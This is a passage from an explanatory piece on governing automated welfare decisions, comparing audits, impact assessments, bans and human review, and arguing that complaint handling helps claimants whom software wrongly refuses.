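More familiar tools include bias audits and impact assessments, in which an organisation examines a system's likely effects before using it. Several of the policies in Green's survey required assessments of accuracy and fairness, but none required agencies to test how people and the algorithm performed together before adopting it. Lawmakers can also ban particular uses. Several American cities have banned police facial recognition, and the EDPS would reject emotion recognition in recruitment outright.

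| Measure | Which problems it reaches | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Green's institutional oversight | Opacity, bias and systemic risk, before launch. It makes leaders answerable but gives no claimant reasons for a refusal | Months of tests and consultation |
| Regulating people and machine together | Systemic risk, and bias if the tests cover it. It does little for opacity or legal security | Detailed standards and an expert regulator |
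| Institutionalised distrust | All four in part, through disclosure, shared decisions and access to courts | More overseers, and lost experience when they rotate |
| Bias audits | Bias, and other faults that affect many people | Verified answers and data on claimants' groups |
| Impact assessments | Bias and systemic risk, and opacity if published | Staff time, and a risk that agencies go easy on themselves |
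| Bans | All four, for the banned use | Any benefit of the software, while human bias remains |

### The case for keeping a person

None of these measures provides immediate help to someone whom the software has wrongly refused. If an update wrongly refuses 100 people a month and the agency audits its system twice a year, up to 600 people could lose their benefit before the next audit. Crick argues that notice, reasons, a way to challenge the decision and redress belong in the same system as technical monitoring, because the people affected matter as well as the reviewer. Catherine Taylor got her housing problem solved because one person looked into her record, and no audit would have done that in time to help her.

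Supporters of human review can add that institutions fail too. Australia's Ombudsman investigated Robodebt in 2017, but the government kept raising debts from averaged income until 2019. A compliance officer had objected to the false debts years before the government backed down. The Dutch tax authority gave its regulator a wrong answer about nationality data. Written justifications can be dishonest, and a majority may approve a system that harms a minority.

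Green demands evidence, but he does not want agencies simply to remove the human and let the software run alone. His criticism concerns the person who judges a result as soon as the software produces it. An agency could adopt his approval process and also employ people to hear complaints. If 200 of the 10,000 claimants complained each month and each complaint took an hour, the agency would need little more than one official, compared with 21 officials to spend 20 minutes on every claim.

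Reviewing decisions only when someone complains saves work, but it fails people who never complain, perhaps because they are ill or assume that the computer is right. An agency can help them by checking whether each successful complaint points to a wider fault. If one complaint shows that the software mishandles claims from people with two part-time jobs, the agency can search its records for similar claims and reopen them without waiting to be asked.
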